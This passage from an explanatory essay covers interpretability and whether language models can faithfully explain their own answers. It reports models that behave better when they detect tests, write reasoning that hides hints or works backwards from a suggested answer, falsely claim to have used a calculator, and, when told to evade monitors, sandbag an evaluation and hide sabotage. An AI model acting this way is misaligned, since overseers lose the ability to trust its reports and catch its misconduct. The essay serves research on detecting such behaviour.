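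As of late 2026, neither of Amodei's deadlines has passed, so his forecast is still open. He based it partly on an exercise in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the teams knew the model had a flaw, which an investigator examining a new model would not know.

Developers have begun to use these tools on models before release, and they report some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In an early example, Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers found internal representations related to the idea that a situation was fake or a test. When they suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved more often, so its good behaviour in tests was partly due to signs that it was being tested. This would have been hard to establish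 from its answers alone.

A finding like this describes a tendency across many conversations, not the steps behind any one answer. Amodei's goal could also be met without tracing individual answers. A reliable way to detect deception would be extremely valuable even if nobody could explain why a model chose a particular word.

An alarm also has to catch problems that nobody knows to look for, and the tracing tools are weakest at this. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding no problem with it should reassure people only slightly. The successful graphs can show that a mechanism exists, but they can't rule out a dangerous one because they leave error nodes and silent features unexplained.

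## Whether a model can explain its own answers

A researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand the attribution graph for one token. Asking the model how it reached its answer takes seconds, and the reply is usually clear. But the reply is more text from the same network and may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. Their attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other found the last digit. Its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 worked like an entry in a memorized addition table and promoted answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest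 to 92.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. When they traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before, not the method the model had described.

The researchers had good evidence that the last-digit feature was real, because it was also active in texts unrelated to school arithmetic. One text cited volume 36 of a journal whose year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

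The mismatch makes sense given how the model learned. Training strengthens whatever computation makes "95" more likely after "36 + 59 =", and two rough paths do this well. Training also makes the model's explanations more like those in its training text, where people describe carrying the 1. Nothing in this process compares the explanation with the activations, so the model learned to add in one way and describe addition in another. Its description is a good justification of 95, but it isn't faithful to how the model got the answer. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings without mentioning position made a similar mistake.

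### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. For example, a model might be asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. If it writes that the third side is 13 cm, it can use that number later to get 30 cm.

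A model might also ignore what it wrote. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where a model miscalculates a triangle's third side as 16 cm, then uses 13 cm in a later step without mentioning the correction. Following the written steps exactly would give the wrong perimeter, so the model must have done some of the calculation without writing it down.

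Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It doesn't have to mention every computation. If a chain of thought is faithful, changing an important step should change the answer.

Anthropic's researchers found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model actually calculated it. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and seemed to be guessing.

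In a third case, the user said that the answer to the cosine problem was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. On the square root problem, changing the suggested answer did not affect the model's final answer.

### What the hint studies found

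Few answers have been traced this closely, so most studies of faithfulness rely on a simpler test. Researchers ask a model the same questions with and without a hint, then check whether its reasoning mentions the hint in the cases where the hint changed the answer. If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of them, the model scores 25%.

In an early experiment from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose the option in that position for the next question too, which reduced their accuracy by as much as 36%. Their explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

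In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They gave the models hints, such as stating the answer in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

These models are now old, and newer studies have found both higher and lower rates. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 reasoning models with public weights and six types of hint. Words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Someone who reads only the final answer may therefore miss an influence mentioned in the reasoning.

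Searching for words is a crude measure, because a model can mention a hint without saying that it relied on it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a language model classed 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while an automated process based partly on searching for set phrases classed 82.6% as faithful. For hints that appealed to the tested model's tendency to agree with people, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The models, hints and measures all differ from those of 2025, so the higher figures don't show that reasoning has become more faithful.

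Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A chain of thought that omits a hint may still describe other steps correctly. But the test counts only answers that the hint changed, so the omission is serious for anyone who wants to know why the model chose that answer over another.

Many researchers rely on chains of thought anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 and estimated that 21.7% had methods or safety claims that depended on the reasoning being faithful. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the figure was 40%.

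### When the written steps matter

Another way to test a model's written reasoning is to insert a mistake and see whether the later steps follow from it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this approach and finds that the effect of the written reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. A model can ignore a mistake in an easy problem that it can solve without writing anything down, but it may need its written intermediate results to solve a harder one.

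OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning.

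When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning by encoding it in apparently unrelated text, so the company thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that require little reasoning.

A chain of thought can be monitorable without being faithful. For example, it could reveal that a model is cheating but misdescribe how the model did a sum. Still, reasoning that omits an incriminating motive leaves out an important part of the explanation. OpenAI's findings show that a more capable model doesn't necessarily write more revealing reasoning. But they come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often its reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary use.

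If a model's reasoning presents a factor as decisive, researchers can change that factor and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. *Position* (2026) describes this test and suggests also using it in training by rewarding models whose behaviour matches their stated reasons.

The test is less reliable when several causes would each have been enough to produce the answer. It would reject a true statement that Clara's new job counted against her, because her postcode alone would have led to the same refusal.

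### Reporting an injected concept

Models have some access to their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic ran on its Claude models in 2025. A report counted as introspection only if it was accurate, it depended on the internal state it described, and the model could not have worked out that state by reading its own earlier output. The model also had to register the state in some way before describing it, a condition the experiments tested only indirectly.

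Lindsey asked a model about a word such as "dust", recorded its activations and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference was a pattern that represented dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its network, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly.

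Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also checked whether the injections made the model more likely to say yes to any question. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was normally no, and the model did not say yes more often.

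A yes from this model is therefore much more informative than a no. If researchers injected a concept in 50 of 100 trials, the model would, at these rates, answer yes in 10 trials and be right every time. It would answer no in the other 90 and be wrong in 40 of them.

Even when a model correctly reports an injected thought, it may invent the details. Injecting random patterns with no known meaning sometimes led the model to report a thought and name something like "mirror" or "water". Lindsey suspects the model made up the content, though it may have detected that something was unusual. In another trial, the model denied detecting an injected thought about the ocean and then wrote, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

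One experiment comes closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said it was an accident. But when he injected the pattern for bread into its activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. Its explanation therefore depended on its earlier internal state and not only on the text. Such an explanation can also be wrong, as it was here, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

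These abilities seem to depend on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. None of the models Lindsey tested without this later training had a detection rate higher than its false alarm rate. Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection was strongest when a model was acting as the assistant it had been trained to be. They report moderate success with no false alarms across a variety of prompts.

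### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic offered an explanation of why models can report some internal states and not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method called the Jacobian lens, which identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Leaving out a rescaling step, it calculates

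token scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. J is a table that estimates how a small change in those activations would affect the final layer, at the current token or a later one. W converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues averaged J over 1,000 prompts, so the scores reflect which tokens the activations generally make the model more likely to produce, whether next or later.

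They use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that combines a small number of these word directions. When they split the patterns for individual concepts into a J-space part and a remainder, the J-space part typically contained only 6–7% of the variation. To test which part mattered for the model's reports, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. They then replaced the pattern for its choice, such as soccer, with the pattern for another sport.

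Replacing only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing only the much larger remainder did so in 5%, even though the researchers scaled both changes to the same size. When they also prevented the new concept from re-entering the J-space, that rate fell to zero.

Another experiment shows what this means for self-explanation. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space:

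| Task | Normal result | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted changes language | Yes | Yes |

The model could report that the language was French while continuing to write in Spanish, because its report and its writing relied on different internal representations. The results were similar across eight passages.

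This suggests that a model can report the intermediate steps of deliberate reasoning better than its more automatic processes. When the model had to say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the lens showed "spider" before the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The two paths Claude used to add 36 and 59 may be automatic, which would help explain why Claude left them out of its account, but that is a guess.

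Anthropic also notes that the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. If someone asks a model why it wrote a particular word, the relevant information may never have been available for it to report. The lens, in its basic form, covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outside researchers can examine the method.

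### Training models to describe activations

If models can report some of their states without special training, developers may be able to train them to do it better. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to report injected concepts. The model later identified an injected concept, "volcano", that had not appeared in that training. This suggests that it had learned more than a fixed list of patterns, but naming an injected concept is much simpler than explaining an answer.

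In 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe what their own features represented and how changes to their activations or inputs would affect their answers. The training examples came from existing interpretability methods. A model generally explained itself better than a different model explained it, even when the other model was more capable. Models may therefore have some privileged access to their own computations.

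The explainer can also be a separate system. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about activations and used it to uncover hidden instructions shaping a model's behaviour.

These descriptions need checking because a trained explainer can learn to guess. If the activations come from a conversation about cooking, "the model is representing food" will probably be right however little the explainer can read from them. Researchers can compare the explainer with a system that sees only the conversation. They can also inject a known concept into the activations and see whether the description changes, or use the description to predict the result of an experiment the explainer has not seen.

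A linear probe can also check what a model says about itself. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a model claims not to be thinking about cats, and a probe for cats could show that the claim is false. But the probe may miss cats in contexts that its makers didn't test, such as metaphors. An explainer trained on the results of current interpretability tools may also learn their mistakes, so agreement with those tools is weak evidence that the explainer is right.

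Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then also behaved better when nobody interrupted it, though they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the related concepts from the J-space largely reversed the improvement. This supports their view that a model's reports and its silent reasoning share some representations.

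### Gödel's theorem and self-explanation

Cheng claims that logic prevents models from explaining themselves, and takes Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself.

Gödel's 1931 theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Such axioms can't prove every true statement about whole numbers. This limits what they can prove, not what they can describe. Gödel's argument even depends on arithmetic being able to describe its own formulas and proofs, which he achieved by giving each one a number.

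Complete self-description is possible even for a very simple set of instructions:

Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it reproduces its exact text. Programmers write programs that print their own code in much the same way. Such a program doesn't explain itself, but it shows that self-reference alone doesn't rule out a complete description.

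Self-reference can make a yes-or-no question impossible to answer correctly. For example, both "yes" and "no" are false answers to "Is your answer to this question 'no'?" A question about why a model has already refused Clara a loan avoids this problem, because nothing the model says now can change the earlier computation. Cheng also cites a result by Ma and colleagues that a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm must be uninterpretable for certain objects. Even if that is right, it doesn't imply that most answers are uninterpretable.

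A report can also be useful even when it is far from complete. If Clara's model correctly reported that her debts had counted against her, the bank could confirm this by lowering the debts in the model's input and running it again. The model wouldn't need to describe its other features or how it produced the report.

### Who explains the explainer

Cheng also objects that using a larger system to explain a model only moves the problem, because someone then has to explain the larger system. This would lead to an infinite regress if people had to understand an explainer before they could use its explanations.

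Researchers can often check an explanation without understanding the model that produced it. If a large, completely opaque model had been the first to identify the Texas features in the Dallas example, researchers could still have confirmed the features' role by swapping in the California features. Similarly, mathematicians can use a simple program to check a proof that a much more complicated program found.

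Cheng argues that people and models can't escape the limit by working together, because neither can fully explain itself. But together they need only explanations that someone can test, and people can run experiments without understanding their own brains.

The regress is a more serious problem when the claim is too broad to test fully. An explainer might report that a model has no hidden goal that would affect its behaviour in any situation. Researchers could test only some situations, so they would have to rely partly on the explainer. They would need a reason to trust it, such as a record of finding goals that other researchers had hidden in models. Even an explainer with a good record might miss a new kind of goal.
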